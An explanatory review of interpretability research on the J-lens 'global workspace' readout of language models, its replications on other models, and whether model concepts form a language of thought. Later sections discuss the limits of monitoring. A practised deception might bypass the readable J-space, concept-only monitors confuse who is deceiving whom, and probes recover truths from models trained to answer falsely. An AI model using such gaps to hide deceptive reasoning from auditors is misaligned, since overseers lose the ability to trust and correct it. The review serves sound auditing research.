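The product *Jh* estimates what the activation contributes to the end of the network. The norm step rescales this estimate as the model does before producing output. The unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ turns the result into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-ranked tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. The logit lens is the same calculation without *J*.

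For example, the researchers asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply". It only counted, but the readout included *halfway* and *done*, which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Readouts like these come from layers about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers just give the next token.

Each token now has its own J-lens vector, the matching row of *W*ᵤ*J*. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these vectors one could build any activation at all, and it would mean nothing to say that an activation consists of words. The J-space therefore includes only what a few vectors can build, in positive amounts:

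*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *c* ≥ 0 and *k* no more than about 25

An algorithm searches for the combination that comes closest to the activation. The limit is 25 because measurements showed that beyond roughly that number, another J-lens vector typically improves the fit no more than a random direction would. The combination explains at most 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions explain. By this measure, the J-space is a small part of what the model represents.

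### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the spider and then retrieve its number of legs. In the middle layers, *spider* ranks high in the J-lens readout, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the model's output.

To test whether the model uses this state, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. They find the amounts *c*₁ of the *spider* vector *v*₁ and *c*₂ of the *ant* vector *v*₂ that together best fit the activation, and replace *h* with

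*h* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*v*₁ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)*v*₂

For example, if the activation contained 5 units of *spider* and 1 of *ant*, the swap would remove 4 units of *spider* and add 4 of *ant*. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The researchers make this change at every position and let the later layers run as usual. The model's top answer changes from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random concept from the same category. The answer that fits the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

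Swapping the hidden step, *spider*, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses *spider* before it has worked out the number. If the *spider* vector already contained a trace of "8", and the swap worked by inserting that answer, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

Arithmetic shows the order of steps more directly. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. The results of the three steps, 21, 42 and 49, at first rise together in the readout's rankings. Then 21 reaches the top at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

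The method also works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model was going to end the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced *fight* with *light*, again at every position, the model wrote "the morning light". The swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, so the planned word was influencing the words that led up to it.

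Swaps fail in a sizeable minority of cases, mostly when the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout. A related test swapped concepts, such as France and China, across many questions. In that test, swapping number words at normal strength never changed the answer. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that don't match its number tokens.

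### A small share of the activation has most of the effect

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so it is not very surprising that swapping them changes the output. For example, when the model had chosen soccer as its sport without naming it, replacing the *Soccer* direction with the *Rugby* direction made it answer rugby. It is harder to tell whether other directions that encode the same concept would work as well.

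Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. For two-step questions, they built similar vectors using activations from prompts that hint at the same hidden concept in different ways, and the J-space part held about 10 to 15%.

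The table shows how often a swap worked with each part. When the task is to name a chosen item, a swap counts as successful if the new item is among the model's top five outputs. For two-step questions, the matching answer must rank first. In the last column, the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values to keep the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

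| Test | J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

All the changes in the naming test were the same size, which favours the J-space part because the remainder is normally almost four times as long. But the researchers also ran a test in which they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The model reported the concept about as often with the J-space part as with pure J-lens vectors. The remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

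The two-step result is more interesting because a concept can affect a calculation without the model saying it. The remainder has some effect here, at 28%. Most of this effect disappears when the J-space can't change, so the remainder seems to work largely by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

### What a model can do without the J-space

A model can process the same information through different pathways depending on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced *Spanish* with *French* at the positions of the question that followed. When asked for the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. *Spanish* appeared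 in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, including those where the swap had no effect.

This swap didn't change the passage, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the Spanish words. A second experiment avoids that problem. Models can learn to break lines at a regular width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. When the model only had to continue such a text, the J-space contained almost no number words, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. The
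 main finding is the absence of number words, since it left the swap almost nothing to exchange. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model had the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or do something further with it.

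The researchers then suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. On translation, summaries, analogies and open trivia questions, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in the J-space.

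Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work, suggested another test. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river" (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came between it and the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

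Gurnee and colleagues sum this up as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but it is hard to tell beforehand which tasks are automatic. They count one-step factual recall as automatic, yet performance fell sharply on the trivia questions, which largely test recall. They admit that they can't predict whether a given computation will use the J-space, and suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever works without it. The claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would then be true by definition, not a finding.

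### What lies outside, and what that means for an auditor

Part of what lies outside the J-space is routine bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues examined activations with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. After they excluded directions that merely promote the next token, at most about 15% of the remaining directions lined up with a handful of J-lens vectors. Typical directions outside the J-space tracked the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

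However, bookkeeping is unlikely to explain everything outside the J-space. About 93% of a concept vector also lies there, even though these vectors are made by subtracting an average over other concepts in the same prompt, which should cancel most of the formatting they share. That 93% could include facts about the concept or the spelling of its name, but the experiments don't show which.

Probes can read some of the properties that a model represents outside the J-space. In one test, researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word *python* rose sharply in the J-lens readout, while a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. By contrast, real past-tense sentences moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations but left the word *past* far down the J-lens ranking. To use a probe, however, a researcher has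 to decide in advance which property to look for.

The coverage condition is that whatever drives a model's behaviour should lie in the part an auditor can read. The J-space meets this condition for some reasoning but clearly fails it for line lengths. It may or may not meet it for harmful behaviour. A model that has to work out a new deception in several silent steps would probably use the J-space, but one that has practised the same deception thousands of times in training might not need to. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, although the J-lens did show revealing words in several of their audits.

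The Spanish passages also show that a word can be in the J-space without affecting what the model is doing, so a suspicious word there is weak evidence until an ablation test shows that it has an effect.

### Could a lens made of words find anything but words?

Every entry in a J-lens readout comes from the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the method would return a list of words even for a model that reasoned entirely in shapes. The method guarantees that the J-space consists of words, which is therefore not a discovery about the model.

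The method does not guarantee that the words matter for reasoning. The average Jacobian comes from ordinary text, and swapping *spider* for *ant* need not change a count of legs. The method does guarantee that J-lens vectors have some influence on what the model says, so a sceptic might still suspect that they only make the model more likely to say particular words.

One result in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues is hard to reconcile with that. They gave the model sentences that imply a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the *France* vector in the earlier part of the middle band made the model about five times as likely to say France by mistake. When they asked which country the sentence did describe, removing the same vector had almost no effect. An impulse to say "France" should make the word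 more likely, but here the vector helped the model avoid it.

An experiment that doesn't rely on the J-lens also supports the middle band. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation lay between the activations for the two countries, roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one or the other. This is evidence that something changes at that depth, but not that the result is a word.

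*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) offers an explanation for why output words should be a good guide to a model's intermediate steps. Anthropic invited the review from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him before it can determine which one it will need. "Basketball" may then be useful for naming his sport, for predicting that an article will mention a stadium, and for much else. Sharing one direction across all these uses is efficient. One of the uses is saying "basketball", so a method that looks for directions leading to that word will tend to find the shared one. A concept used by only one other part of the model would not need a shared direction, and the J-lens might miss it.

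Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, approach the same question mathematically. Let *f*(*h*) be the average vector at the end of the network, over the present and later positions, that follows from an activation *h*. The best linear prediction of *f*(*h*) from *h* uses the matrix

*W*\* = Cov(*f*(*h*), *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹

which is ordinary linear regression. To connect this with the J-lens, they use integration by parts, which gives

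average Jacobian = −E[*f*(*h*) *s*(*h*)ᵀ]

where *s*(*h*) is the gradient of the logarithm of the activations' probability density. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, then *s*(*h*) = −Cov(*h*)⁻¹(*h* − μ), and the average Jacobian equals *W*\*. On this account the J-lens approximates the best linear forecast of what the model will say. It fails in early layers because the rest of the network is then far from linear and the activations are far from Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error shrank toward the output.

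This can't be the whole explanation, because a lens can forecast a model's output well and still miss the reasoning steps that lead to it. The tuned lens, an older method trained to match the model's final output, tends to skip those steps. On a question whose hidden step is *Mars* and whose answer is *red*, it gives *red* from 38% of the way through the model. The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding hidden steps. Nanda points out that regression picks up everything that usually goes with a concept, including conclusions the model has yet to draw, while a Jacobian measures only the effect of a tiny increase in the concept itself. The tuned lens is an inexact stand-in for regression here, since it targets only the next token. The J-lens would be the same as regression if activations were Gaussian, so if Nanda is right, it may work partly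 because real activations are not.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average Jacobian. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised their average score for finding hidden concepts across six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1. Results on two-step questions did not improve, and they describe the work as in progress.

### What happened on another model

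Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using only 25 passages. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Asking it to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The results of the tests with typos and with several languages replicated. The middle band was less clearly separated from the other layers than in Claude.

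The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate, which Nanda says may be because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The two-step questions seemed to replicate weakly, but the team then found that swapping the answer directly always worked better than swapping the hidden step. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city, rather than identify France and then Paris. Both *France* and *Paris* could contain that Frenchness. In that case, swapping *France* for another country would change the answer without replacing a step in a chain of reasoning. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden step worked better than swapping the answer, which this explanation would not predict. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to distinguish this explanation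 from step-by-step reasoning.

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate, which seems right for the J-lens as a way of finding relevant words. But poetry, arithmetic and two-step questions test unspoken reasoning most directly, and on Qwen two of these tests failed while the third result has a simpler explanation. The main exception is the test with several languages, where swapping the hidden word did make the matching answer more likely. Gong and colleagues add some support from five open models, in which swapping one multi-word concept for another moved answers in the expected direction. Overlap like that between France and Paris could also produce such a shift, so the causal evidence is still much stronger for Claude than for other models.

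### The workspace behind the J-space

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a shared store of limited capacity. In another commentary in the collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that even if a model has such a store, which they call the W-space, it is unlikely to be exactly the J-space. For example, the tokenizer has separate entries for "dog", "DOG" and "chien", but the W-space might need only one. The W-space might also contain a concept for "sheepdog", which may have no token of its own.

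A measurement by Gurnee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the middle band, the next feed-forward block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Early in the band, it amplifies the sparse autoencoder directions that align best with the J-space even more than it amplifies J-lens vectors. Those directions don't have to match a single token, so they may be closer to the ones the model uses.

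Butlin and colleagues also consider the evidence strong that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but inconclusive on the stronger claim that these representations form one connected stream, which information enters and leaves through shared mechanisms. The best evidence for a shared mechanism is a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. Switching off this 1% of heads in the middle band cut the rate at which the model reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues reply that these heads stand out only on average and may carry just fragments of the J-space.

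An auditor could concentrate on reading one stream well if all flexible reasoning had to pass through it. But if there is only a collection of accessible states, each with its own connections, an auditor could read many of them and still have little assurance about the rest.

### Concepts longer than one token

The easiest gap to see is between concepts and single tokens. The J-lens picks up "blackmail" only as *black*, and "photosynthesis" as *phot*. Longer tokens help a little. Qwen's tokenizer includes Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", which appeared in the model's readouts on ambiguous sentences.

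Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the "template lens", they had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages, and computed the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. This lens decodes "blackmail" as a whole word, and replacing *Tchaikovsky* with *Beethoven* changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German. The lens performed about the same on words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But researchers have to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. That fits the doubt about regression, because the template lens approximates the J-lens through the same theorem that Yan and colleagues use.

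Their second extension, the "oracle lens", trains two extra models, one to suggest phrases and one to turn the phrases back into directions. On a piece of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which names the bug. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after rescaling.

In August 2026, Gong and colleagues tried a method that needs less compute, called Concept Lens. It takes promising first tokens from the J-lens, such as *black*, and has the model complete them in the context of the prompt, which might give "black hole". It then derives a vector for each candidate from a neutral sentence, as in their "airport" experiment, and compares that vector with the original activation. This comparison guards against completions that only sound plausible, because the score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to produce the phrase. On 2,400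 questions with a hidden multi-token concept, Concept Lens ranked the right concept in its top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged across five models, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The figure rose to 54.5% when Concept Lens started from a related reader called the R-lens.

In one of their examples, the model received two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of them contradictory, and answered both times that Noor is the youngest. The readout included *contradiction between the statements* only for the contradictory version. An auditor comparing only the two answers could not have told that the model had registered the problem.

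Most of the misses came from the first step, the search for candidate concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to the list by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases. The model's activations evidently matched the concept well, but the search had often left it off the list. This is a weakness for auditing, because the most important concept may be one that nobody thought to include.

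## Do these inner words form a language of thought?

The J-lens returns a list of words without their arrangement, so a readout that contains *dog*, *bites* and *man* fits a dog biting a man as well as a man biting a dog. Its inventors concede this limit. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out that Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space records which role each concept plays, and that rearranged versions of a sentence produce nearly the same top words. Swapping *spider* for *ant* shows that a single unspoken word can serve as a step in a model's reasoning, but whether a model has a language of thought depends largely on whether it also represents how the concepts in a thought are arranged.

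### Fodor's hypothesis and the connectionist reply

Jerry Fodor set out the hypothesis in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975). He proposed that thinking is largely inference over sentences in a mental language. He thought this language was something like a computer's machine code or the notation of formal logic, not English or any other spoken language.

One argument for a language of thought, as Porot and Mandelbaum explain in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (2025), starts from people's ability to think new thoughts without apparent limit. For example, few people have ever wondered how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations each year, but anyone can. A finite stock of concepts and rules for combining them that can be applied repeatedly would explain this ability. The argument's weak point is that it relies on what a mind could do in principle, since nobody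 ever thinks infinitely many thoughts.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn avoided that problem in 1988 with the argument from systematicity. As the example of Jerry and Paul illustrates, a mind that can represent *aRb* can generally also represent *bRa*. We would expect this if both thoughts are built from the same three parts, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured unit in a network.

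Their target was connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain the mind. The main reply came from Paul Smolensky, who showed in 1990 how a network can combine parts by multiplying vectors. Give each role a vector and each person a vector, and write

Louise called Abdel = **Louise** ⊗ **caller** + **Abdel** ⊗ **called**

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Exchanging the two people gives a different result, so the order is not lost. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the sum by **caller** gives back exactly **Louise**.

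Defenders of Fodor object that a sentence literally contains the word "Louise", whereas the sum contains no part that is the Louise vector. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, therefore count such products as a simulation of compositional structure. Other critics have replied that a network that really behaved systematically would only be implementing Fodor's kind of system in different hardware. This part of the dispute matters less for auditing than for a theory of the mind. A reader that can recover "Louise" as the caller is useful however the network stores the name, but it has to know the role vectors first.

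### Three kinds of mental language

Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, calls Fodor's version "Classical" because its symbols and computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer. A nonclassical version still has representations that act as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences, but they are not digital, and their processing depends on more than syntax. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out the classical version for brains and supports a nonclassical one. Language models run on digital chips, but their concepts seem to be directions in graded vectors, and moving a vector further along a direction often has a stronger effect. Any language of thought in them is therefore probably closer to the nonclassical kind.

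A different tradition, going back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, holds that people think partly in the natural language they have learned and internalized. Fodor, by contrast, had to treat the mental language as largely innate because, as Piccinini notes, a mind is unlikely to learn something like computer code from surroundings that contain none. Language models start from random weights and learn from text that includes both ordinary language and code, so they could learn either kind of inner language.

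Quilty-Dunn and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require choosing between these views. They list six properties of a language of thought: discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate-argument structure, logical operators, inferential promiscuity and abstract content. They expect these properties to occur together, but they don't treat the list as a strict definition, and a system can be more or less language-like on each property.

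### Separable parts with abstract content

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say a representation has **discrete constituents** when one part can be removed and the rest kept. One can delete "square" from the phrase "pink square object" this way, but not the shape from a picture of a pink square, because the same part of the picture shows both shape and colour. Language models meet this criterion fairly well. For example, when *ant* replaces *spider* among a model's inner words, the model still answers a question about legs.

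A constituent should also keep its identity when its surroundings change. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), classifiers trained on simple English templates also found names, countries, occupations and foods in stories and in Spanish translations. The country classifier found exactly the right countries in 92% of the stories and 88% of the translations. For foods, the figures were 85% and 58%. So the parts are stable, though not perfectly, and the test covered only words from fixed lists.

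The same result is evidence for **abstract content**, which means representing a category without its particular details. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for transit infrastructure. It responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, and a picture could hardly represent a category that general.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues tested whether concepts are shared across languages by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. The Chinese prompt is the most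 informative because Chinese shares almost no spelling with English or French, so similar spelling is unlikely to explain the shared features.

Researchers still disagree about whether models "think in English". In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 while it worked on prompts in other languages. The middle layers often favoured the English word for the answer before the last layers switched to the right language. One explanation is that the model translates into English and back. Wendler and colleagues preferred the explanation that the middle layers use concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English, the main language of the training data.

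The lens can't easily separate these explanations, because it has to turn every state into tokens. Even a language-neutral concept would appear as a word in some language, often English if the model was trained mostly on English. The swap from "small" to "hot" is better evidence, because it shows that the model uses one set of features in three languages. It doesn't show that the model treats all languages equally, and Lindsey and colleagues also found signs that the model's default output language is English. Of the six properties, abstract content has the strongest support.

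### Which attribute belongs to whom

If a text mentions Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, the model has to represent who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt found in earlier work that the activation at a name is roughly a sum of two vectors:

activation at "Alice" = content(Alice) + binding(1)

The activations at "Alice" and "Laos" contain matching binding vectors, while "Bob" and "Peru" share a different one. If a researcher swaps the binding vectors of Alice and Bob, the model outputs that Alice lives in Peru.

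Feng and colleagues used this to build "propositional probes", which read whole statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos) from the activations of Tulu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2. The classifiers find the names and attributes, and a binding score then decides which ones belong together. To get this score, the researchers first moved the binding vectors of the two people to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they measured *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the right answer after a nudge *x* to the names and a nudge *y* to the countries. *F* starts at 0.5 and rises only if the two nudges match. The second derivative

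*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

therefore shows which pairs of directions bind. The top 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough to exchange the attributes of two people. They also worked for a third person, although the texts used to find them had only two.

Each test text described two people with three attributes each. The table compares asking the model with reading its activations. The score is the number of statements found in both the answer and the truth, divided by the number found in either, so a perfect score is 1.

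| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last two rows, the model gave false answers while its activations still contained most of the truth. This is the best example so far of what an auditor could gain from reading structure. The score was only about 0.3 when a random set of directions replaced the binding subspace, so finding the right words is not enough.

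The probes' scores are lower when all six statements have to be right: 55% for the stories, 26% for the Spanish ones, and 9% for the Spanish ones after the adversarial training. The binding score also became noisy with three people. In a test with stereotyped occupations, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that some of the bias enters when the model links a person to a gender, before it answers.

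### Do roles stay the same when their fillers change?

**Role-filler independence** requires more than pairing roles with the correct fillers. The agent role should be represented the same way whether John or Mary fills it, and John should be represented the same way whether he loves or is loved.

The clearest evidence for a language of thought comes from a small network. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 37.8-million-parameter transformer from scratch on short programs. A program might contain the lines "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j" among irrelevant assignments, and the network has to give the value of *w*. Finding the value can take up to four such steps.

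The network first learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favour numbers from the first lines of the program, which brought it to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the assignments, and got over 99.9% of new programs right, though it still used the earlier shortcut when the answer was on the first line.

Wu and colleagues then looked for separate representations of names and values. They found 26 components of the activations that encoded the variable's name and 10 that encoded the number. Swapping in only the number components from another program changed the result as intended in 92.17% of cases, and swapping in only the name components did so in 87.08%. So either the name or the value could change while the other stayed the same. The network had no built-in mechanism for variable binding, which counters the claim that networks can't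 learn it. But it learned from 450,000 programs designed to require this skill, and training on ordinary text may reward it less.

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether three much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3, keep track of who did what to whom. They used sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", in several constructions, so that the models couldn't identify the role from word order or grammar alone. After each sentence they asked who had treated someone. Gemma 3 27B named the right person 99% of the time, the smaller Gemma 88% and Qwen 79%. A system of the kind Fodor described should do equally well whichever person did the treating, so Qwen's errors on about one in five simple sentences count somewhat against it having such a system, although the format of the question may also have confused it.

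A linear probe on the activation at the end of the sentence identified the role in 97.5 to 98.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. With only the J-space part of that activation, its accuracy was 57.3 to 58.7%, slightly worse than with a random subspace of the same size. More flexible probes didn't close the gap. With the J-space part removed, accuracy was almost as high as with the whole activation. So the models do represent who did what to whom, but almost entirely outside the words that the J-lens can read.

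These probes were trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues held out one pair, such as driver and passenger, and read the activation at the person's own token, accuracy fell to about 60%. When they read it at the end of the sentence, accuracy fell below chance, which they attribute to the setup. Poor transfer would be expected if models multiply role and person together, as in Smolensky's scheme, because a role would then look different for each person. But it would also be expected from a probe trained on only two pairs. Role-filler independence is therefore well supported in the small network but uncertain in large ones.

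The J-space may still contribute to working out roles. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's token lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy on a comparison task stayed at 92%. Removing random directions had almost no such effect. Qwen showed no comparable drop, and the smaller Gemma's result is hard to interpret because its accuracy on the comparison task also fell. Perhaps the larger Gemma uses these words to work out roles but doesn't record the result in the J-space. Dawlah and colleagues also tried and failed to change roles by steering, but this is weak evidence because their check that the editing method worked at all failed too.

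### Predicates without verbs

A **predicate-argument structure** applies a predicate to something, and the result can be true or false, as in "John smokes". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the representation itself to have these parts, so a network with a single unit for "John smokes" would express the statement without having the structure.

Propositional probes seem to find such structures, but they don't detect the predicate. In the test texts, the only relation between a person and a country is that the person lives there, so the method reports LivesIn whenever it connects the two. It would presumably give the same output for "Alice fled Laos". Feng and colleagues showed that the model's activations link Alice to Laos, but a human still supplies the relation.

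The doctor and lawyer sentences come closer, because the probes there distinguish the two arguments of a verb. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) found that a linear probe could read the current properties and relations of each entity in a text from BART and T5, two earlier language models. Editing these representations changed what the models wrote in predictable ways. Nobody has combined these results into a method that extracts the predicate, its arguments and their order from arbitrary sentences. Models probably represent this structure for simple facts, but the evidence covers only parts of it.

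### Is there a NOT?

The evidence is weakest for **logical operators** such as *not*, *or* and *if*. An operator should be a separate part that works the same way on any statement. A system with operators can conclude B from "A or B" and "not A", whatever A and B are about.

Models can clearly respond to negation. Asked to name a country that a passage was *not* describing, Claude used its *France* state to avoid saying France. But responding to negation doesn't require a symbol for *not*. Porot and Mandelbaum warn about the same problem in research on infants and animals, who could represent "there is no rabbit in the park" by imagining a park without a rabbit. A network might do something similar by weakening *rabbit*. A convincing test would extract a direction for negation from one set of sentences, insert it into unrelated sentences and show that it reverses their truth value. Studies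 of how models solve small logic problems, such as *A Implies B* (2024), examine the right kind of task, but a model could solve such a problem without a reusable operator.

Logical words appear in J-lens readouts. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, *BUT* appeared when researchers had written the start of a reply that went against Claude's preferences. The word suggests some kind of objection but doesn't identify the two things in conflict, so it works more like a warning than a logical operator.

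### One concept, many uses

**Inferential promiscuity** means that a representation can be used in many different inferences, automatically and without the help of spoken language. For a language model, the natural equivalent is inference that happens before it writes anything.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying the same swap, such as *France* for *China*, to many different questions. If each question relied on a separate copy of the concept, a single swap could not change all the answers. The answer fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. That is far more than one would expect from separate copies, but about half of the trials still failed at double strength, perhaps because some questions use representations that the swap doesn't reach.

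Changing a model's weights can have similarly wide effects. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding sees preliminary evidence in such cases of "tacit knowledge", meaning a rule that isn't written down anywhere in the system but still causes its behaviour. Tacit knowledge would be enough for useful inference, but Fodor's language of thought requires sentences that the system processes by their form.

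Wu and colleagues' network follows the form regardless of the content when it traces *w* to *j* to *k*. One attention head handled both the second and the third step, so the network reuses at least part of the procedure. For large models, there is good evidence that concepts are used in many inferences, but little evidence that logical form drives those inferences.

### Words in one place, structure in another

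Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six properties to cluster in the same kind of representation. In language models, different parts of the residual stream seem to have different properties. The words in the J-space have abstract content and are used in many inferences, but contain almost no information about roles. The binding subspace connects people with their attributes, but contains little information about who the people are or what the attributes mean. On this evidence, the inner words alone are not a language of thought. The residual stream as a whole is a better candidate, at least for simple facts, though it would be a nonclassical language of thought.

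The structure may not be in one place even for a single text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories in which objects move in and out of boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes did not find the overall state of the boxes in the activation at the final token. Wu and colleagues likewise found that their network tracked only what it needed for the answer, not the complete state of the program. A model may keep the pieces at different positions and combine them only when a question requires it. An auditor who looks for a complete list of statements in one vector could then find nothing, even though the model answers correctly.

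The location can also shift between texts. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace that encodes relations and proposes using it for monitoring. The subspace changes position between contexts, but these shifts follow a regular pattern. If the pattern holds more widely, a tool for reading the subspace could correct for the shifts, but it could not rely on one fixed set of directions, which is what the J-lens uses.

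### What an auditor misses

The ambiguity of *user*, *developer* and *deceive* makes monitoring harder. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor which reads only concepts would react similarly whether a model was plotting against its user or had noticed the user plotting against it. Customer-service models frequently encounter dishonest users, so such a monitor would raise many false alarms, and an auditor who learned to dismiss them would probably also dismiss an alarm about a model that really was plotting.

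The same problem affects negation. *Deceive* could be active because the model is planning to deceive someone or because it has just decided not to. An auditor would also miss the kind of mismatch Feng and colleagues found, where a model's activations link Alice with Laos but its answer puts her somewhere else, because a list with *Alice*, *Laos*, *Bob* and *Peru* looks the same whether or not the answer is honest.

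The J-lens loses some of the model's information about agents and patients, since a probe on the full activation identifies the role almost perfectly. An auditor could therefore run a role probe alongside the J-lens to check who is deceiving whom. But somebody has to choose the relation in advance and collect labelled examples of it, and the probes of Dawlah and colleagues worked poorly on people who were not in the training data. Auditors can test for a few relations they already suspect, but they can't yet get a full account of what a model represents about who is doing what to whom.

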